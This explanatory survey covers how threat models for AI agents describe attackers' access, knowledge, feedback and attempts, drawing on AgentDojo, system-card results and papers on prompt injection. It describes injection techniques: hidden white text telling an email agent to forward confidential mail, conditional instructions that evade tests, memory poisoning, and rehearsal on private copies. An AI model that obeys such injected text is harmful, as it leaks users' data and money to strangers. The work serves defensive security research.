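# Realistic Attacker Capability Assumptions in Threat Models for AI Agents

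## How AI agents are attacked and what a threat model says

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Agents answer email, browse the web, write software and pay bills for their users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A stranger can sometimes word a web page or an email so that the agent does something its user never asked for. Developers test for this before release and publish the results, usually as a percentage.

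Anthropic reported that attacks on its Chrome browser extension, running Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, succeeded 1.4% of the time, and warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". Working 99% of the time might be good enough for a machine part that fails at random, but attackers search for the inputs that succeed and reuse them. For this reason, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a security monitor that is right 99% of the time is still exploitable. To judge a claim that an agent resists 99% of attacks, a reader therefore needs to know what the attackers knew, what they could access or change, and how many tries they had.

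The number of attempts an attacker gets can change how secure an agent appears. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies the model) describes a test in which an automated attacker was given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 tries got through in about a third of them. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.56% chance, about 27 scenarios would have been broken, so some scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than others.

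This section covers attacks on agents, in which somebody subverts an agent that its owner is using for an honest purpose. Criminals also use agents to attack other people's systems, but that is a different problem with different defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, makes the same distinction.

### The agent loop

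A user might ask an agent to read the week's email and draft replies to any meeting requests. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, permissions, filters and logs. The harness puts the system prompt and the user's request into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. It may also add documents from a database. The model may reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and parameters, such as a request to list the unread messages. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next call based on the whole context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps, of which the database lookup and the written reasoning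 are optional.

The vulnerability arises when the harness appends the result to the model's input. A conventional program can take commands and data through separate interfaces, but a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words it processes. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Harnesses mark the segments with separators, but the separators are also text, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat the words after one separator as an order and the words after another as information. Wang and colleagues write that inputs with different levels of trust share a context without any isolation of privilege, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

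Training the model to ignore anything in a tool result that looks like an instruction would break a lot of ordinary work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to let a tool's documentation change its behaviour, because that is how it learns to use the tool. Wang and colleagues add the examples of configuration files and of conditional tasks, where the right action depends on what the agent finds. The agent therefore has to judge which of the instructions it comes across to follow.

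In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read while doing someone else's task. Anthropic gives the example of an email that looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text on a white background, which the user doesn't see but the agent processes. The hidden text contains instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies.

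In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes an input meant to make the model break its developer's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. Jailbreaks mostly aim to produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections tend to target a particular person's data, files or money. Some writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user types the malicious text, but under this distinction that case is a jailbreak because the user is the attacker. The distinction affects what an attacker can do, since a jailbreaker can type whatever they like and read the reply, while the sender of the vendor email may never see what the agent did with it.

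### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker a system is supposed to withstand. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe attackers by their goal, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that cost should count as a further dimension. For agents, it is convenient to treat cost as a budget. The sender of the vendor email can illustrate all four dimensions.

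The *goal* is to obtain the user's confidential messages. Security people sort goals into breaches of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (the system does the wrong thing) and availability (the system stops being useful). Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, and in 30 of them the attacks targeted integrity, typically by trying to hijack the agent's actions.

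*Knowledge* covers what the attacker has found out, such as the user's name and the model behind the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, measured how much those two facts help. An attack text that named neither the user nor the model succeeded 45.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Including both names correctly raised the rate only to 47.7%, while getting either one wrong roughly halved it. An attacker who is unsure of the names therefore does better to leave them out, at least with that text.

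*Capabilities* are what the attacker can do, as opposed to what they know. This attacker can put text in the user's inbox but can't edit the system prompt, alter the user's request or read the agent's logs. A threat model that implicitly assumes any of those powers describes a different attacker.

The *budget* is the number of tries, or the amount of computation or labour, that the attacker can use. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known attack algorithm, GCG, runs 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens. An attacker with a private copy of the model can run these queries unobserved, but one who sent 256,000 test emails to a stranger's assistant would be noticed.

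Papers usually compress knowledge and capabilities into a level of access:

- With white-box access, the attacker holds the model's weights.
- With query-only access, they can send inputs and see outputs.
- With data-only access, they can only write content that the agent, or its training run, will later read.
- With component access, they supply something the agent loads as trusted, such as a plugin.
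- With physical access, they change objects or signals that the agent's sensors perceive.

The vendor-email attacker has data-only access to the target. They might also have bought their own copy of the same product to practice on, which would considerably improve their odds.

### How researchers test a defence

AgentDojo set a pattern for testing agents that researchers still use; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, all filled with dummy data. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. In the bank, the user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file, and the injection task to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The tester places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, then runs the agent. Afterward,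 ordinary code inspects the final state of the bank to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to use fixed checks rather than a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks (240 cases), Slack has 21 and 5 (105), travel has 20 and 7 (140), and the bank has 16 and 9 (144), for a total of 629 cases. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. AgentDojo also measures the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share of cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without doing anything for the attacker.

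Those extra numbers are needed because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. One defence in the 2024 tests, a classifier that stopped the agent whenever it suspected an injection, raised so many false alarms that the agent became markedly less useful. A tool filter, which had the model choose the tools it would need before it saw any untrusted data, did better and cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This worked largely because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker's tasks required writing or sending. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter offered no protection.

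A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent wasn't capable of doing what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. AgentDojo can partly check for this. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, it can run each injection task as if it were a legitimate request to see whether the agent can do it at all.

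AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task, so testers can put the attack text where the agent is sure to look. This gives them an advantage over a real attacker, who can't be sure that the agent will open an email containing the attack. The reported rate is therefore the chance of success given that the agent reads the attack, and an estimate of risk in use would have to multiply it by the chance that the agent does so.

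If no legitimate task in a benchmark requires the agent to follow instructions it finds in its data, a defence can score well by making the agent ignore all such instructions. Later benchmarks address this gap. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, adds helpful instructions from third parties and also has longer tasks. Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark for the same reason, and found that many defences had scored well on older tests by suppressing context the agent needed.

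Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the result applies only to the conditions tested. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios against professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system so that its maker can fix it), with ten attempts at each scenario. No attack succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on, and a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection. This is a very good result, but without the added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, zero out of 129 is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of around 2% of scenarios. That estimate applies only to attackers like those in the test, and more capable attackers could succeed more often.

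### Static, adaptive and transfer attacks

A static attack reuses a fixed text whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on two defences that work by prompting. Spotlighting marks off segments of the input with special delimiters so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept revising its text in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

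Sandwiching failed against one text that presented the attacker's task as a required step towards the user's own. Reminding the model of the user's request does nothing against such a text and may even help the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that repeating the prompt would probably not work against an attacker who planned for it.

An attack can use heavy computation without being adaptive. Some attacks follow a gradient, a calculation from the model's weights of how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen output. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run such an algorithm unmodified against a defence it wasn't designed to beat. Adaptive attacks also don't need gradients. The search that broke spotlighting and sandwiching didn't use them, and neither did the human contestants who produced 265 successful attacks on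 spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

A transfer attack is developed on one model and used on another. It is useful to attackers who can't experiment on the target, and it works when the models share a weakness. The Opus 5 coding test used a transfer attack, although the system card lists it under adaptive attackers. The automated attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios with an earlier set of models, then applied what it had learned to the new ones. Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair description of the scenarios and attempts the attacker was allowed, but the test was less permissive about access to the model. An attacker that had tuned its attacks on Opus 5 itself might have achieved a success rate above 0.56%.

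## What white-box, query-only, data-only and physical access mean

Suppose a company sells an assistant for email and calendars. It searches the user's inbox, drafts and sends replies, and creates or accepts appointments. It also keeps notes on the user's preferences from week to week, accepts photos and spoken requests, and lets the user add plugins. The assistant runs on a language model inside a harness that the company keeps private. An attacker's options depend on which of the five access levels they have.

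### The five levels

An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. They can run the model on their own hardware, inspect its internal states and use gradients to tune an email. They can also alter the weights, but only in their own copy, which doesn't affect the victim's assistant. An attacker can have this access to the email assistant's model only if the company used a model with public weights or somebody stole the weights.

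Anyone with an account on the email assistant has *query-only access*, since they can send it requests and see its replies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that query access varies by service. Some let the caller adjust how the model generates its output, and some return probabilities along with the text.

Anyone who knows the user's address has *data-only access*. They can send the assistant an email or a calendar invitation, but they can't use the assistant themselves. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr ran such a test for *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A user asked the agent who else was invited to a networking event. The calendar entry for that event contained the attacker's text, and the agent emailed an address the attacker had chosen.

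Data-only access also covers text written to be included in training data, which NIST treats as a separate capability. An attacker might buy a web domain that a public dataset lists as a source and replace its pages. They would have to do this long before the assistant went on sale, and would have little chance of learning whether it worked.

An attacker with *component access* might supply a plugin for the email assistant that finds free meeting slots as advertised but also copies outgoing messages to its author. Software packages and instruction files that the agent loads as trusted are also components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists a real incident in which a connector for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. The usual list of white-box, query-only, data-only and physical access omits this attacker. Data-only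 access is the closest match, but it understates what the attacker can do, because a plugin can contain code that runs whatever the model decides, while an email affects the assistant only if the model acts on it.

An attacker with *physical access* can change what the assistant's sensors perceive. For example, the attacker might print instructions on a concert poster, which the user photographs so that the assistant can add the concert to the calendar. In ordinary computer security, "physical access" means being able to handle the machine itself. Here the attacker doesn't need to touch the user's phone, but the poster has to be where the user will photograph it, and the text has to be legible in the photo.

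### Five questions behind each label

White-box and query-only describe what the attacker can see of the model, while data-only, component and physical describe what the attacker can change around the agent. An attacker can easily have both kinds of access at once, for example by downloading an open model, tuning an email against it, and sending the email to somebody whose assistant runs on that model. A complete description of this attacker needs both labels, white-box and data-only.

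A complete description answers five questions:

1. What can the attacker read of the model?
2. What can they write, and where?
3. What do they know of the deployment, including the user's task, the system prompt, the tools and the defences?
4. What feedback do they get after an attempt?
5. How many attempts do they have?

The table lists what each label specifies. "Open" means the label doesn't specify an answer, so the threat model has to.

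| Access | Reads of the model | Writes | Knows of the deployment | Feedback | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states, gradients | Any input to their own copy; open for the victim's agent | Open | Complete on their own copy; open for the victim's agent | As many as they can afford on their own copy; open for the victim's agent |
| Query-only | Outputs, sometimes with probabilities | Their own requests | At least what a customer sees | Replies to their own requests | Open |
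| Data-only | Nothing | Emails, invitations, web pages, training text | Open | Open, often none | Open |
| Component | Nothing | Code, tool descriptions, instruction files | Open | Open, but a plugin with network access can report back | Open, but one installed plugin can act many times |
| Physical | Nothing | Objects, images or sounds near a sensor | Open | Open, often only what they can watch | Open, but each try takes effort on the spot |

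Even the settled cells leave room for variation in what an attacker can write. In *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can insert instructions at a designated place in a document or message but can't edit or delete what is already there, which is roughly the power of someone commenting on a shared document. The attacker in *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole content of one source that the agent retrieves, as the owner of a web page could.

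The channel that carries the attacker's text also matters. *ASPI* (2026) covers an attacker whose text reaches the agent in the answer to a clarifying question. The agent asked for that answer and expects it to contain something it needs from the user, so it may be more likely to follow instructions there than in an ordinary email.

How much feedback attackers get depends partly on what they want. If an attacker uses an email to tell the assistant to forward confidential messages, they know the attack worked when the messages arrive. If nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the model refused, a filter removed the email, or the user never asked the assistant to open it. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete an appointment may not find out even if the attack succeeds.

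An attacker can also make up for not knowing the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes injected instructions that apply only if a stated condition holds, for example if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. Such instructions can also evade defences that test the agent on a substitute task, because the condition may not hold during the test.

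### How recent papers classify attackers

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. NIST's grey-box examples include an attacker who knows a model's parameters but not its training data, which describes most people who download an open-weight model. Nasr and colleagues would call the same person a white-box attacker, because their definition covers anyone who has the architecture and parameters, can observe internal states and can compute gradients.

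Nasr and colleagues test defences in three settings: white-box, outputs with scores, and outputs only. Scores are the numbers, such as probabilities, that a model assigns to its possible outputs. They help an attacker see whether a failed attempt came closer to working. *JevBreak* (2026) studies models that make decisions about incoming text, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint, and that return a probability for each possible answer. Operators use these probabilities to set a threshold for acting on the answer. If the person writing the complaint can also see the probabilities, they can check whether each edit brought the model closer to the answer they want.

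An attacker without access to scores can make a rough substitute. Hofer and colleagues had a second language model grade the agent's response to each attack from 1 to 10, based on how strongly the agent seemed to intend to carry out the malicious goal. Their automated attacker could use these grades to improve failed attacks, even when the agent had taken no harmful action.

In all three settings, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker send the model any input and use a lot of computation. They want to find out whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break, and they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but it means none of the settings describes a stranger who can email the assistant without being able to query it.

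In addition to model access, which is either white-box or black-box, Hofer and colleagues classify attackers by their knowledge of the instance, meaning the particular task and environment under attack. A *single-task* attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what the environment contains, including file names and addresses. A *task-universal* attacker knows only the kind of work the agent does, and looks for one text that will succeed across many tasks.

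The mathematics shows why these are separate. Let *x* be the attacker's text, *y* the output they want, and *c* everything else in the model's context, including the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. A single-task attacker looks for the *x* that maximises

P(*y* | *c*, *x*).

The weights allow an attacker to calculate this probability and its gradient, but only for a context *c* that they know or have guessed. A task-universal attacker collects *k* example contexts, each with its own desired output, and looks for the single *x* that maximises the sum

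P(*y*₁ | *c*₁, *x*) + P(*y*₂ | *c*₂, *x*) + … + P(*y*ₖ | *c*ₖ, *x*).

Hofer and colleagues trained their attacks on 18 pairs of user and attacker tasks and held out AgentDojo's travel environment to test whether the attacks carried over. Universal attacks did about as well overall as single-task ones, so attackers lost little overall by not knowing the exact task. But the researchers assume that even the task-universal attacker has the prompt templates and tool descriptions, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure when its design is public.

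He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, find a similar ambiguity in the word "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows the defence, which the paper calls "defense-adaptive". Security researchers often use it for an attacker who revises an attack over repeated attempts after watching the target respond, which the paper calls "iterative-adaptive". The attacker in the paper's threat model can adapt in both ways, because they know the architecture, input format and defence, and can query the deployed agent repeatedly.

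### What "black-box" leaves open

Four of the 2026 papers call an attack black-box because the attacker can't see the model's weights or internal states, but their attackers otherwise have little in common. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an automated attacker that works through a catalogue of injection techniques. Gong and colleagues tested injections that change a small part of an otherwise correct answer, and Chen and colleagues built a system that revises an injection after each failure. Hofer and colleagues used a tree search, in which a language model writes variants of an attack and keeps the best.

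| Black-box attacker | Knows the user's request? | Feedback | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues, single-task search | Yes, and the contents of the environment | A grade, the agent's reply and its tool calls | A search up to five levels deep, run four times |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Yes | Success or failure, and a transcript | A limit of 133 to 601 per AgentDojo scenario, depending on the strategy |
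| Gong and colleagues | Yes, along with the tool descriptions and a correct answer | None, because the attacks are fixed in advance | Three |
| Chen and colleagues | No | The agent's visible actions and the tool results | Repeated revisions up to a set limit |

Chen and colleagues' attacker isn't told what the user asked, which makes them look the most realistic at first, but they can see the agent's actions, and these often reveal the request. If the email assistant looks up Friday's free slots and then opens a message from a particular client, the attacker can easily guess what the user wanted. The agent also performs the same task again after each revision, so the attacker can compare versions under nearly identical conditions. A stranger sending email to the assistant can't see its tool calls, and by the time a second email arrives, the user may have asked for something else.

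Damianakis and Psounis call their threat model deliberately permissive. They say their numbers are neither an estimate of the risk from attackers in the wild nor a limit on what attackers outside the study's scope could do. They chose this model because an attacker who knows the scenario and can keep trying is the best at finding any remaining weaknesses in a robust model.

The number of queries an attacker can make varies even more widely than the table suggests. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a malicious customer who at first knows only the public interface and its refusal messages, but can send unlimited prompts and adjust to every reply. For closed models, *ObliInjection* (2025) describes an attacker who develops the attack on several open-weight models without querying the target. This attacker controls one item among many, such as a single product review, and doesn't know the order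 in which the model will read them. They guess the user's instruction and write imitations of the other items to practise with. NIST says a black-box attacker "might have query access", so "black-box" covers both of these attackers.

The two call for different defences. The company behind the email assistant could limit requests per account and close accounts that behave suspiciously, which would slow down the malicious customer but would not affect somebody who practises on open models at home. The home attacker depends on the company's model sharing weaknesses with open ones, so switching to a less similar model might stop them, but the customer can attack whatever model the company uses.

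"Black-box" also doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic reports that on a public red-teaming benchmark, attacks on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. A reader told only that the attacker was "black-box" couldn't know which rate to expect. The 1.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in Chrome is the share of individual attacks that succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

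### Four hard cases

**An open-weight model in a private harness.** Suppose the company built the email assistant on a model that anyone can download. The attacker has the weights but not the context *c*, because the system prompt, tool definitions and user's request are all private. They can compute exact gradients for a guessed context and hope that the result carries over to the real one. The company may also have fine-tuned the model, in which case the public weights only approximate the deployed ones, and the gradient calculation leaves out any filter in the harness. He et al. add that an agent alternates between writing text and running tools, and gradients can't pass through an ordinary tool call. This attacker has white-box access to the base model but data-only access to the victim's agent, so calling the whole attack white-box would exaggerate what they know.

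If the target is a closed product that anyone can subscribe to, the attacker can buy a subscription. This gives them an *own copy*, meaning a copy of the target product or model that they obtain and test attacks on in private. They set up a mailbox with invented correspondence, email themselves the attack, ask the assistant to summarise the inbox, and watch what it does. After enough rehearsals, they send the best version to the victim. From the victim's side, this is one email from a data-only attacker who gets no feedback. A threat model that counted only emails to the victim would include a single attempt, although the attacker might have made a thousand.

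The rehearsal is imperfect because the victim's inbox, plugins, saved preferences and actual request will all differ from the attacker's guesses, and the company may update the product in the meantime. It is also private only from the victim. The company can see the rehearsals and could look for accounts that keep sending themselves injections, but nobody can do this when the attacker rehearses on a downloaded model.

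**A public repository.** Suppose a volunteer software project runs its own version of the assistant to answer mail from contributors, and keeps the configuration in a public repository. Anyone can read the system prompt, the list of tools and the rules about what needs a maintainer's approval. An outsider still has data-only access to the running agent, but they know almost as much about its design as its operators do. If the underlying model is publicly available, they can build their own copy of the system. They still lack the project's passwords and the contents of its mailbox, and being able to read the configuration doesn't let them change it. But if a maintainer accepts their proposed edit to the agent's instruction file, they move from data-only to component access.

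An insider, such as a colleague of the user who sends an injection by email, also has data-only access if they can't see the weights or edit the system prompt. But they may know the user's projects and habits, see the shared calendar, and routinely receive the assistant's replies. The harness may also treat their email differently. Chang and colleagues give the example of a system that labels mail from outside the organisation as untrusted and internal mail as trusted. In such a system, a defence that restricts only untrusted content will let the colleague's injection through. An insider who administers the assistant, and can edit its system prompt or install plugins for everyone, has component access.

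Outsiders can sometimes gain a trusted position too. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that planted instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. The text comes from an untrusted source, but the assistant may treat it as trusted guidance when recalling it in a later session. If the email assistant saved a stranger's instruction among its notes on the user's preferences, a single email would give the stranger much of what an attacker normally gets by supplying an instruction file.

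## What published papers assume and what deployed systems expose

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 compared the attackers assumed in security papers with the access that deployed systems give outsiders. Both predate the wide use of agents and deal mainly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. The usual attack on a classifier is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model mislabels it. Researchers typically judged a model by the share of altered test inputs it still labelled correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already remarked that it was unclear how this measure applied to real deployments.

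### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Seventy-eight of the 88 considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none measured the human effort involved. The papers also used labels inconsistently, so an attacker who lacked only the training data was white-box in one paper and grey-box in another. Apruzzese and colleagues don't dispute the individual papers, and say the problems appear only when the literature is taken as a whole.

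Industry participants at a 2022 seminar repeatedly said that "real attackers guess", and the paper examines three cases relevant to that claim. For one of them, a security company supplied data from a working phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades, and no evidence that attackers had computed gradients. But the sample includes only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the experts would never have seen a page optimised so well that the detector confidently passed it as harmless.

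Facebook's spam filter has four layers. The first ones block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the filter by sending it many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer may not know which part of the system caught them or whether a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that academics can rarely test systems like this, because companies keep them closed and realistic imitations are hard to build.

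The third case is a contest in which, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports, nine entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detection models without changing how the pages looked. Entrants earned a point each time a page got past a model, and ties went to whoever had made fewer calls to the models. Four entrants got all 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 calls. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000, even though they knew something about the system's internals. The entrant who made the most calls, 110,222, scored 3 points.

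The winning team used 320 queries and was the last of the top four to submit, while the team that used 608 was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their expertise, and argue that query counts are a poor measure of effort because an attack that uses few queries can take a lot of time. The contest shows that experts can beat several models with a few hundred queries and no access to the weights. It doesn't show how attackers behave when extra queries carry no penalty, because the rules rewarded using fewer.

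The title claims more than the evidence can support, as the researchers admit. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients, but they write on their poster, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks. Later papers still cite the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients for evasion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent support. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by choosing changes at random and keeping the best. If so, defenders can't rule out optimised attacks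 just by assuming that attackers don't use gradients.

### What 271 practitioners said about access

Grosse and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking people who build AI systems what outsiders can reach. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered all or part of a questionnaire. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind evasion and five other kinds of attack:

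- Poisoning tampers with training data to make a model less accurate.
- A backdoor makes the model misbehave when it sees a chosen trigger.
- Model stealing copies a model, usually by querying it.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Attribute inference reveals other properties of that data.

All six were possible against at least some of the systems. White-box evasion was possible against the systems of 4.1% of respondents, and black-box evasion against those of 34.6%. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let third parties only send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the result, which is roughly the position of someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant.

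The papers gave attackers too much control over training data. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the data. Fewer than about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and 30.3% took none. But larger shares were more common than 10–30%, so some systems were more exposed than the papers assumed.

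There was a similar mismatch in the number of queries:

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. However, the rows overstate the mismatch, because respondents gave the most queries they allow, while the papers report the fewest their attacks need. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or no limit, which about 24% of respondents reported, so the papers' assumption was reasonable for those systems.

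The sample leans towards Europe and North America and includes only English speakers, and the researchers put its margin of error at around 6%. Respondents could report only the channels they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. Each respondent counts once, however many people use their system. The researchers also left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. This is a bigger problem when applying the results to agents, because many agent developers build on another company's model and would have been excluded on similar grounds.

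But some of the answers are relevant to agents. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model and 88.8% used open-source code, so an outsider who couldn't alter a company's training data might still have supplied a model or code that the company uses.

### Lists of "real-world" attacks

Documented incidents, like papers and questionnaires, can be an unreliable guide to what real attackers do. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, collects case studies of such incidents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They count an attack as real only if it took place outside academia and the attacker meant harm, and the cases often failed this test. In some, researchers had attacked a commercial product without malice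 or had reported a flaw to its maker. In others, a criminal would have had an easier way to reach the same goal, or no reason to try. For example, researchers copied a commercial translation service for a single pair of languages. Such services support 100 or more languages, and copying all of them would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times. Raff and colleagues see little reason to do that instead of building a translator from scratch.

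Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, looked at how the attackers in four ATLAS cases got their access. Three of the cases were the work of researchers:

- One team found the source code and credentials of the facial recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server.
- Another noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was including its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails, and used them to train an imitation of the model.
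- Kaspersky, a security company, attacked its own malware detector.

In the fourth case, the only crime of the four, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone that bypassed the camera to feed synthetic faces into a facial recognition system, then used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices. They apparently had unlimited tries. Eykholt and colleagues note that all four cases depended on a leak or on unrestricted querying, and that the defenders seem not to have tried to stop the querying.

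Eykholt and colleagues also complain that reviewers hold attack papers to a lower standard than defence papers. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse evades a system that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker has the detector's weights and knows part of the hospital's access log. They calculate that knowing 30% of a week's log would mean knowing about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector.

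These critiques show that a case list can't be used to count malicious attacks, but they don't show that such attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, including the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That exclusion makes sense for a paper about automated attacks, but it removes the kind of attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues say is the most common.

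### Counts for agents

Wang and colleagues classified nine of the 37 prompt injection papers in their survey as white-box and 28 as black-box, based on the attacker's access. The white-box group includes attacks that use gradients, use output probabilities, or poison the training data. Someone who plants text in a training set may never see the model's weights, so the attacker probably needs the weights in fewer than nine of the papers. Some of the 37 papers attack a plain language model or a simple application rather than an agent. The survey includes them because the same attacks could work on agents.

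A larger count points the same way. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers, of which 86 were about threats to agents. Of those, 77 stated the attacker's access to the model:

| Attacker's access to the model | Share of the 77 papers |
|---|---|
| Queries only | 51.9% |
| None needed | 27.3% |
| White-box | 15.6% |
| Partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions | 5.2% |

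Few threat papers assumed that the attacker had special access inside the agent. Access to tool execution was required in 5.8% of them, and direct write access to the agent's memory in 2.3%.

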